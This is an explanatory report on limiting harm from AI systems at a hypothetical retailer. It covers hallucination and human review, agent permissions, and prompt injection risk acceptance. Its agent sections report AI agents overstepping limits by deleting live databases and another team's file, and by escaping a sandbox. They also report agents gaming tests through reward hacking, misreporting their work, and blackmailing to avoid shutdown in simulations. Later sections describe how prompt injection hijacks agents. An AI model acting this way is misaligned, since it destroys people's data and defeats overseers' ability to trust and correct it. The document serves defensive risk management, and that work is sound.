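**Retrieval from trusted documents.** Software finds relevant passages, such as the refund policy, and gives them to the model along with the question. This works best when the passages contain the answer. *HalluWorld* found that leading models were close to perfect on facts they could observe directly, but still made mistakes when they had to remember earlier observations or predict the effects of an action.

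Models are more likely to fabricate an answer when the documents do not contain one. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) asked models about things that did not exist in the documents provided. GLM-4.5 fabricated nothing when given about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), but fabricated answers in 7.9% of cases when given 128,000. The rate for its successor, GLM-4.6, rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the text grew longer. Legal research tools with retrieval also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

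The retailer should therefore give the system short, relevant passages instead of the whole help site, and test it on questions that the help pages don't answer. Links to sources don't solve the problem either. The Decoder describes an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which 91% of Google's AI Overviews were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones.

**Abstention.** A company can instruct a model to decline to answer when it lacks evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. With the instruction alone, two models never answered when they should have abstained. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 6% of cases, and a more elaborate method reduced that to 4%, a difference of one question. By the rule of three, a model that makes no errors on 50 questions could still have a true error rate as high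 as about 6%.

The two better models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. If the retailer's chatbot did that, up to 4,000 customers a day would need another way to get an answer. Refusals may also affect some customers more than others. In Gardner's study, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

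**Narrower use.** The clinic restricted its chatbot with a prompt instruction and a word filter. According to the judgment, the chatbot has not been able to repeat the false titles since, but the fix doesn't prevent errors on other subjects. The retailer could go further and have ordinary software calculate each refund from the order record, with the chatbot only passing on the result. I know of no published measurement of how much this kind of narrowing reduces errors overall, but the retailer can estimate the benefit from its own sample. If half of the costly errors concern refunds, no longer letting the model decide refunds would remove up to half of the costly errors.

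**Human review.** People can check outputs before anyone acts on them, but they often miss errors when they can see the system's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only about 45% of the time. These rates may not carry over to the retailer, because checking a refund promise against a written policy is easier than reading a mammogram.

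Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, yet courts keep finding invented cases in their filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lawyer, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill AI, 2026). Many involve people without a lawyer. In June, licensed lawyers accounted for 496 of 1,598 cases, according to American Legal Blogger (2026). Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training. We can't tell from the database how often lawyers miss a fabricated case, because nobody counts the ones they catch before filing.

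The retailer can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by mixing known errors into their work. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%, with a likely range of 67% to 89%. If they then find 12 real errors in a sample, the sample probably contains about 15. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the measured rate will be too high.

Reviewing every answer would be impractical, because 40,000 answers a day at one minute each would take 667 hours, the work of more than 80 full-time staff. The retailer could instead require approval for any answer that promises more than, say, £50, and ask the reviewer to look up what the policy allows before seeing the chatbot's figure.

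## How to limit harm from AI agents acting within their permissions

When a retailer's chatbot gives a wrong answer, someone has to act on it before any money is transferred. A coding agent runs commands itself, so it may delete the customer database before anyone reviews its work. Security controls limit what the agent can access, but they don't determine whether it uses that access as the company would want.

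### What security controls do for an agent

Identity management gives the agent its own account instead of an engineer's, so the retailer can tell the agent's commands from a person's and switch the account off without locking anyone out. Least privilege limits that account to the access the agent's work requires, so an agent that doesn't need to delete customer records cannot delete them by mistake. Sandboxing runs the agent in an isolated copy of the system, away from live data, where its errors do little harm. Logging records each command and its result, which helps engineers reconstruct what happened and sometimes reverse it.

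Access controls set which accounts may do what to which objects. A rule can let an agent delete files in a temporary folder, but it can't be used to check whether one of those files is another team's only copy. That depends on what people in the company intended, which the access system doesn't record. A command that clears an old test database may differ from one that destroys a live database only in the database name.

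Narrower permissions can prevent only some of the harm. The retailer should remove the agent's permission to delete customer records. But an agent that repairs software has to overwrite code and change settings, and it can do damage with either permission. Without them, it could only suggest changes for an engineer to make. That may be right for the payment system, but it would make the agent much less useful elsewhere.

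Sandboxes can also fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This was a security failure because the agents exceeded their access. An agent that stays within its access can still do harm, and an attacker who hijacks it can make it do more harm.

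### How agents misbehave

The most damaging behavior is the destructive shortcut, in which an agent removes something in its way that someone else needs. Faisal describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Agents also cheat on tests of their work, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose an engineer asks the retailer's agent to fix the refund calculation and make the tests pass. The agent may write code that detects the test cases and returns the expected answers, so every test passes but customers still get the wrong refund.

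Agents sometimes do more than they were asked, such as rewriting a whole module when the request was to correct one line. This overeagerness is the most common complaint in the 3,607 public user reports collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. An AI classifier labelled 43% of the reports as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking, with some reports given several labels. It rated about a fifth of the reports as significant or severe. Nobody verified the reports, and users seldom post about agents that did as they asked, so these figures don't show how often agents misbehave.

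Misreporting makes the other three harder to find. The agent that deleted the build file finished without reporting it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. The retailer's engineers should check the log and the state of the system before they believe the agent's summary.

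### Deletions and outages in 2025 and 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups, according to its founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent did this with one call to Railway, the company's hosting service, reportedly in nine seconds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

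An alarm would not have helped much, because nobody can respond in nine seconds. The backups failed because the same call could delete both them and the database. The retailer rated its nightly backup as partial protection against the coding agent, but should change that rating to none if the agent's account can also delete the backups.

The other well-documented case comes from Amazon. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* describes a second incident, involving another Amazon agent, and quotes a senior employee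 who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the second incident did not affect any customer-facing cloud service.

In a public statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed the December outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but the company said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Employees gave a somewhat different account in an earlier Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, saying that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person.

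If Amazon gave its agents an operator's permissions by mistake, a control failed and the deletion was an ordinary security failure. If Amazon intended those permissions, the controls worked as designed and the agent failed in normal use. Amazon has a reason to prefer the first explanation because it sells Kiro. Either way, the permissions explain why the agent could delete a live environment, but not why it did. Amazon's diagnosis is still useful, even if it is incomplete, because Amazon can correct permissions more reliably than an agent's choices.

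### What it costs to approve irreversible actions

The retailer can't have a second person approve every action the coding agent takes, but it can require approval for the irreversible ones. Suppose the agent takes 50,000 actions a month and one in 10,000 is destructive, meaning that it permanently removes something the company wanted to keep. That is an average of five destructive actions a month. If 2% of all actions are irreversible, reviewers receive 1,000 requests a month, including all five destructive ones. If they catch 80% of the destructive actions, they stop four and let one through.

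The figures are invented, but varying them shows where the arrangement is fragile:

| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Permanent losses a month |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 | 5 |
| Approval for irreversible actions; reviewers catch 80% | 1,000 | 1 |
| The same, but reviewers catch only 50% | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Reviewers catch 80%, but the filter misses one irreversible action in five | 800 | 1.8 |
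| Approval for every action; reviewers catch 80% | 50,000 | 1 |
| Three quarters of irreversible actions made reversible; approval for the rest | 250 | 0.25 |

One loss a month is an average. If the losses occur independently, about 63% of months will have at least one.

At three minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 50 hours. If an engineer costs £40 an hour, the retailer pays £2,000 a month to prevent four losses, or £500 per loss. That is cheap if a typical loss is a day's orders, but expensive if it is a folder that someone can rebuild in an hour. The agent also has to wait for each answer, so a request it makes at midnight may delay the work until morning.

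The three minutes also depend on how many agents one person supervises. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, often runs 100 coding agents at once and complains that "the cognitive load on me managing this is so high", according to The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella says AI agents need identities, permissions, and audits like employees*.

Reviewers' attention is harder to plan for. Of the 1,000 requests, 995 are harmless. A reviewer who handles 50 each working day will see a destructive one about every four days, and one who approves everything unread will be right 99.5% of the time. The retailer therefore can't tell from the share of correct decisions whether a reviewer has stopped reading. It can plant requests that should be refused and measure how many are caught, as it does for the people who check the chatbot's answers. Planting 20 a month also gives reviewers more to find,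 raising the share of requests that should be refused from one in 200 to about one in 40.

Reviewers catch more if the approval request gives the exact command, the system it affects, the number of records involved, and whether a backup exists that the agent can't delete. Ordinary software should supply these facts, since the agent's description may be wrong. The database also has to reject any deletion that lacks approval. Instructing the agent in its prompt to ask first is not enough, and a filter that reads the agent's commands can miss a deletion if the agent puts it in a script and then asks to run the script.

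Making more of the agent's actions reversible is a better use of effort, as the last row of the table shows. The retailer can hold deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, keep backups under a password the agent doesn't have, and try new settings on a copy of the system first. If these measures make three quarters of the irreversible actions reversible, and destructive actions are spread evenly among them, reviews fall to 250 a month and permanent losses to about one every four months. The agent will still make mistakes that staff have to undo. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail to every customer, can't be reversed, so they should still need a person's approval.

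### What tests show about cheating

How many bad actions an agent takes also depends on its model. The start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Faisal reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

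| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its results. Small differences between models may not be meaningful, since the likely range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%. The tests also repeat the same 25 scenarios, which doesn't show how a model would behave in others. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

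A model's score can change greatly when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited code aimed at the test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of agents running that model cheated when working alone.

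Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each piece accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw cheating code labelled accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

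Cheats still influenced other agents after being caught. An AI reviewer running the same model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer did far better than the 80% assumed for the retailer's staff, which suggests that AI review could handle some approvals, at least for faults visible in code. A warning from an honest agent helped most when it came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had accepted the cheat.

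Cheating carried over to new work within a conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with a blank record. Of the agents that had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also blank. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The retailer could therefore start a new session after it finds a cheat. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

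Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. That result may not extend to related models or other settings. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

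### Why test rates are not rates in use

The retailer can't multiply Gray Swan's percentages by its own workload. Researchers build test scenarios around an opportunity to cheat, and most real tasks may not offer one:

cheating rate in use = share of tasks that offer a shortcut × share of those in which the agent takes it

If one task in 50 offers a shortcut, a model that takes it 62.8% of the time cheats in about 1.3% of tasks, and a model that takes it 0.8% of the time cheats in about 0.02%. Nobody knows what share of the retailer's tasks offer a shortcut, and an agent may find shortcuts that no tester thought of.

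Small changes in the setting also affect how often agents cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated when the record was empty. When lone agents read one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Many companies give their agents the same information.

Models may also behave differently when they treat a situation as real. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulated dilemmas from 2025, the model misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. A low rate of misbehavior in testing is therefore only weak evidence that a model will behave well in real use.

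Every published cheating rate depends on what the testers could detect. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to find cheating and treats its results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. NIST searched older test records for cheating and describes its figures as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using software that reliably detects when an agent takes one.

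Comparisons can also mislead when one rate is per task and another is per action. If each of the retailer's tasks takes 100 actions, 50,000 actions make up 500 tasks. Five destructive actions in separate tasks would then affect 1% of tasks but account for only 0.01% of actions. Gray Swan's figures are shares of runs, so they would look more alarming beside the per-action rate than beside the per-task rate.

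The retailer can get a better estimate from its own log. By the rule of three, it needs 30,000 actions without a destructive one before it can be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. The coding agent takes about 18 days to perform that many actions. Software can list every deletion and overwrite in that period, and an engineer can check whether anyone wanted them. To measure cheating, the team could use Efroni's method and plant a few detectable shortcuts in a test copy of its software.

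### What training changes

Only the developer can change a model's underlying behaviour, and some kinds of training do this much better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional situations, where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system declining to misbehave in very similar situations, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

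Another training set used quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice but took no action itself. Training on these examples matched the best earlier result, about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Training on cases that resembled the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader assessment, so it made the remaining problems harder to detect.

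A supplier's good score on a well-known test may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model on similar cases. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and the retailer should keep its planted shortcuts private too. The retailer should also test its agent with the tools it will use. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents.

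Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the experiments, and they concern deliberate wrongdoing in invented stories. An agent that deletes a database because the data looks like clutter may need different training, so the results don't justify the retailer dropping its approval requirements.

### Whether agents are ordinary insider risks

Security teams already deal with people who have legitimate access and may misuse it. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that companies should treat AI models the same way, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, even without malice. A company should therefore give any such actor an identity, limit its privileges, log its activity and contain it.

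Nadella draws on a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions, so the controls on an agent should sit outside the model. Companies should be able to reconstruct what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account, and no model should be the only check on its own work. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells AI systems and security software, so it would profit if companies followed this advice, but the advice is sound. PocketOS needed a limit outside the model, and Amazon's engineers skipped a second approval that the company normally requires for people.

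Neely (2026) points out in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that being brilliant doesn't earn an analyst signing rights over the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Companies record who may sign for what in a register of delegated authority, but few list their AI agents there. The retailer could start by adding the coding agent to its register, along with the actions it may take alone, who granted that authority, and who can stop it.

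Other parts of an insider programme have no good equivalent for AI agents. Investigators look for motives, such as a grievance, a debt or a job offer from a competitor. An agent that takes a destructive shortcut is usually carrying out its assigned task, so it has no such motive for investigators to detect beforehand. In Anthropic's simulations, however, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, which looks much like a motive. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments when it published those results.

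Employee screening works only partly for AI agents. An employer checks a candidate's history and assumes that the person it interviewed is the one who starts work, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new version then runs in every copy at once. Carelessness can also do more harm in an agent than in a single engineer, because fifty copies of the agent may all make the same mistake on the same day. Probation is easier to apply to agents. The retailer can start an agent in a sandbox, widen its permissions as its record improves, and return it to the sandbox after each change of model.

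The comparison with employees is weakest on deterrence. Fear of losing their jobs or going to prison restrains many employees, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose. One of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing deterrence. Agents read in the shared record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the agent responsible "was penalized". Even so, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

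Insider programmes can allow employees fairly broad permissions because most have reasons not to abuse them. The retailer can't rely on an agent having those reasons, so it should give the coding agent less freedom to delete and overwrite than it gives an engineer doing the same work. It also needs a named person to answer for how the agent uses its remaining permissions.

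## How to handle attacks that controls reduce but cannot stop

An attacker can make the retailer's coding agent leak passwords without breaking into its account. Planting text in a web page or bug report that the agent reads may be enough. An attack like this threatens confidentiality, so it belongs in the security register. Security teams usually remove a weakness by patching the faulty software, but no patch removes the weaknesses behind prompt injection, crafted inputs, poisoned training data or the extraction of training data. The retailer can make these attacks rarer and less harmful, but somebody must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

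### Why patching does not close these weaknesses

Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

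Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the customer's text, so the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. A model may therefore follow hidden text in a CV, an example David C also uses, as if the recruiter had written it. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training models to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking which text is data. Neither method creates a barrier inside the model, which has to read the CV to score it.

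An attacker can craft inputs that cause a model to make errors without including any instructions. A model learns from examples to distinguish, say, a strong CV from a weak one, and an attacker looks for small changes that alter how it classifies a CV. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, traces such weaknesses to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining can be expensive, and sometimes no fix is feasible. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), researchers have studied crafted images for more than a decade with little progress on resisting them.

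It can also be hard to say what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues mention people who wear sunglasses to make facial recognition harder. Most job applicants reword their CVs to suit the advertisement, and no clear line separates that from manipulating a model that screens them.

The effect of poisoned training data stays in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so cleaning the data helps only if someone also retrains the model. The retailer cannot clean the data or retrain the model when it rents one, because only the supplier has the data. If a model keeps learning from new data, an attacker can poison it again after each clean-up.

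Training can also leave pieces of individual records in a model, and an attacker may recover them by questioning it. Restricting access to the original files doesn't prevent this, because the information leaks through the model's normal answers. A company can filter the answers, but keeping confidential records out of the training data is safer. Sinha and colleagues point out that once developers release a model for anyone to download, they can't fix its weaknesses.

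Security teams have had to manage permanent flaws before. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure but entrenched part of the internet's routing. In such cases engineers fix the individual exploits they can, make attacks harder, and build other defences around the flaw.

### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

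The NCSC article argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. It calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can persuade to use its privileges on their behalf. Buyers should be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The article also warns of a wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their applications without planning for these attacks, as happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010.

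Developers agree that a full solution to prompt injection is unlikely. OpenAI says so in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser, and compares the problem to online scams. A model that OpenAI had trained to attack the browser's agent found an e-mail that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The Decoder objects to the comparison because people can learn to spot a scam, whereas only the developer can repair the model. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't make the model easier to repair. In June 2026 OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, likewise traced the problem to how language models read text, according to Tech Times' *AI Agent Security Hits Its Reckoning* (2026).

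They disagree more about whether a partial defence is good enough. Willison (2025) rejects the argument that, because no security is perfect, a measure that works 99% of the time is worthwhile. Parameterised queries work every time, and nobody could safely run a database on the web if they failed 1% of the time. But no equivalent exists for language models, so the retailer has to choose between a partial defence and keeping the model away from the task.

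### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates have fallen quickly in some tests. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a similar test in which 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

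The same document gives very different rates for other tests of the same model:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | With safeguards against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks from public contests | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

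A success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. In the coding tests, the attacker was an AI system from Gray Swan that had trained on the 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers can rarely do this, so Anthropic treats the last row as a stress test. The contest figure, by contrast, could understate the risk, because a model may resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. The Decoder reported that 2.0% of attacks in an earlier version of that test got through to Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In the September version, which included 670 more attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%.

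In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 had a failure rate of 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's tests in August used different attacks, so their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material it was given to read (TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*).

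None of the 1,100 attack attempts in web browsing succeeded, which is encouraging but not conclusive. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be almost 0.3%, and the attacks were first developed against an older model. Researchers also keep finding ways into real products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one target was Claude for Chrome.

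All the successful attacks in the last row of the table came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software sends it requests that look like risky cybersecurity work, and it received about 64% of the requests in that test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The safeguard against one kind of misuse had therefore increased exposure to another. The retailer should ask its supplier which model will answer when a safeguard redirects a request, and test that model too.

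### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, that chance is about 63%. A filter that halves p to 0.05% lowers that chance to about 39%.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
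|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If an improved filter lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker can offset the improvement by sending ten times as many messages. Even a thousand attempts may take little effort, because an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and, as Anthropic notes, reach every agent that summarises one of them.

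Real attempts are not independent. With safeguards on, 2.05% of the earlier coding attacker's attempts succeeded. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 98% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18 of 40 (45%). It failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded repeatedly in others, so the formula can overstate the danger to a particular system. The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again.

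Safeguards cut the share of the stronger attacker's attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without safeguards, so a filter may do little against an attacker who keeps trying.

Limiting the consequences is more dependable. Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot pay refunds, and attackers make 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success (these figures are invented). They should succeed once on average. If the chatbot can pay up to £5,000 per refund, the average loss is up to £5,000, and halving the success rate halves it. Setting a £50 limit per refund in the payment software cuts the average loss to at most £50 without improving the filter. If the attackers find wording that works every time, the worst case is £5 million without the limit and £50,000 with it. The retailer can reduce that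 further by allowing one automatic refund per order and pausing all automatic refunds when the day's total looks unusual.

The filter is still worth having because it reduces the number of incidents staff have to clear up. Blocking particular phrases achieves little, since attackers can reword a request endlessly. David C expects attackers to need practice, so a run of rejected commands in the log may warn staff of an attack before it succeeds.

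### Designs that limit a hijacked system

The NCSC article advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text a model reads will also control the model's tools, and to use ordinary software to restrict what those tools can do. It recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

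Under this rule, the retailer's chatbot can show customers their own orders and request refunds that policy allows, because customers could do the same on the website. It can't read another customer's address, no matter how persuasive a message is. The coding agent loses access to its server passwords while it reads public web pages. The screening model can return only a number from 0 to 100, so hidden text in a CV can't make it e-mail the other CVs to a stranger.

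Each restriction makes the system less useful or gives staff more work. An agent without passwords can't look up an error message online and repair the live system in one session, so an engineer has to transfer the work between sessions. A screening model that returns only a number can't explain a score to the recruiter. If one in ten of the chatbot's 2,000 daily refund questions concerned more than £50, staff would have to handle 200 cases a day, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. OpenAI recommends letting its browser agent work logged out of websites where possible, but an agent that isn't logged in can't check an order or answer an e-mail. Companies may be tempted to remove such limits after a few months without trouble, even though the system may simply not have been attacked yet.

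Restricting what a model can do doesn't help when an output it is allowed to give causes the harm. A candidate who hides instructions in a CV only wants a higher score, which the screening model is allowed to give. The retailer therefore needs to check the result. Software could compare the text the model received with the text visible on the page, and a recruiter could read every highly ranked CV before inviting anyone. The recruiter would probably notice an unqualified candidate at the top, but not an honest candidate who was pushed off the shortlist.

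### How to accept the risk that is left

If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, David C concludes, the task may not suit a language model. The Decoder doubts that anyone can yet justify using agents for banking or confidential documents. For uses the retailer decides to keep, ISO/IEC 27001 already requires the risk's owner to accept what remains after treatment. A signature beside "prompt injection, low" would satisfy few auditors and inform nobody. The record for the refund chatbot might instead look like this:

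| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Worst case | An attacker who has placed real orders obtains undeserved refunds of up to £50 each |
| Uses ruled out | Larger refunds, changes to bank details, access to other customers' messages |
| Controls it relies on | Limits in the payment software, a log of every refund, a switch that stops automatic refunds |
| Evidence | Results of hostile tests, including tests that assume the chatbot is already hijacked |
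| Reopened by | A new model or fallback model, a new tool or permission, a successful attack, refunds above the usual range, a published attack on the same product |
| Expires | After six months, even if nothing has changed |
| Signed by | Head of customer service, with the head of security confirming that the limits work |

Written policy has to forbid the uses the retailer has ruled out, and the software has to make them impossible. Someone also needs to watch for the events that would reopen the decision. For example, a supplier may change its fallback model without telling customers, so the retailer should ask for notice in the contract and repeat its hostile tests on a schedule.

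The head of customer service signs because the refunds come out of that department's budget, and because whoever signs must be able to switch the chatbot off. If the worst case exceeds what that person may spend or lose for the company, someone more senior should decide. A supplier can't sign for the retailer, and a project manager whose bonus depends on the launch shouldn't sign either.

A security specialist can estimate how easily someone could hijack the chatbot and check that the payment limit holds. Those checks don't show whether a £50 loss matters, how many refunds are normal in January, or whether staff could take over if the chatbot went offline. In recruitment, the specialist may not know that recruiters interview only the top ten candidates, so one manipulated CV deprives an honest applicant of an interview. A manager who knows the business but not security may dismiss a 0.1%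 chance of success as negligible without asking how many times an attacker can try. The signer therefore needs to know enough about both to question the estimates, and the security team should give the chance of success over 1,000 attempts as well as for one.

Musser and colleagues want companies to consider the interests of a vulnerable system's users, and of the people it affects, when deciding whether to keep it running. The head of customer service can accept a loss of refund money on the retailer's behalf, but the head of recruitment can't accept an unfair rejection on an applicant's behalf. If the retailer keeps the screening model, it should let rejected applicants ask for a person to read their CVs, and count how often that changes the result.

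## Whether AI governance should be separate from security

Some advisers want companies to govern AI separately from security, while others would add AI to the existing security programme. They often misunderstand each other because "separate" can mean three things.

A company has separate criteria if it judges AI systems on matters that a security assessment doesn't cover, such as how selection rates compare between groups. It has a separate owner if someone other than the head of security is responsible for AI risks. It has a separate management system if AI gets its own policy, risk register, audits and management reviews, and perhaps its own certificate. The retailer could adopt any of these without the others. For example, it could add a fairness test to its existing register and make the head of recruitment responsible for the result, while keeping a single management system.

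### The case for separating them

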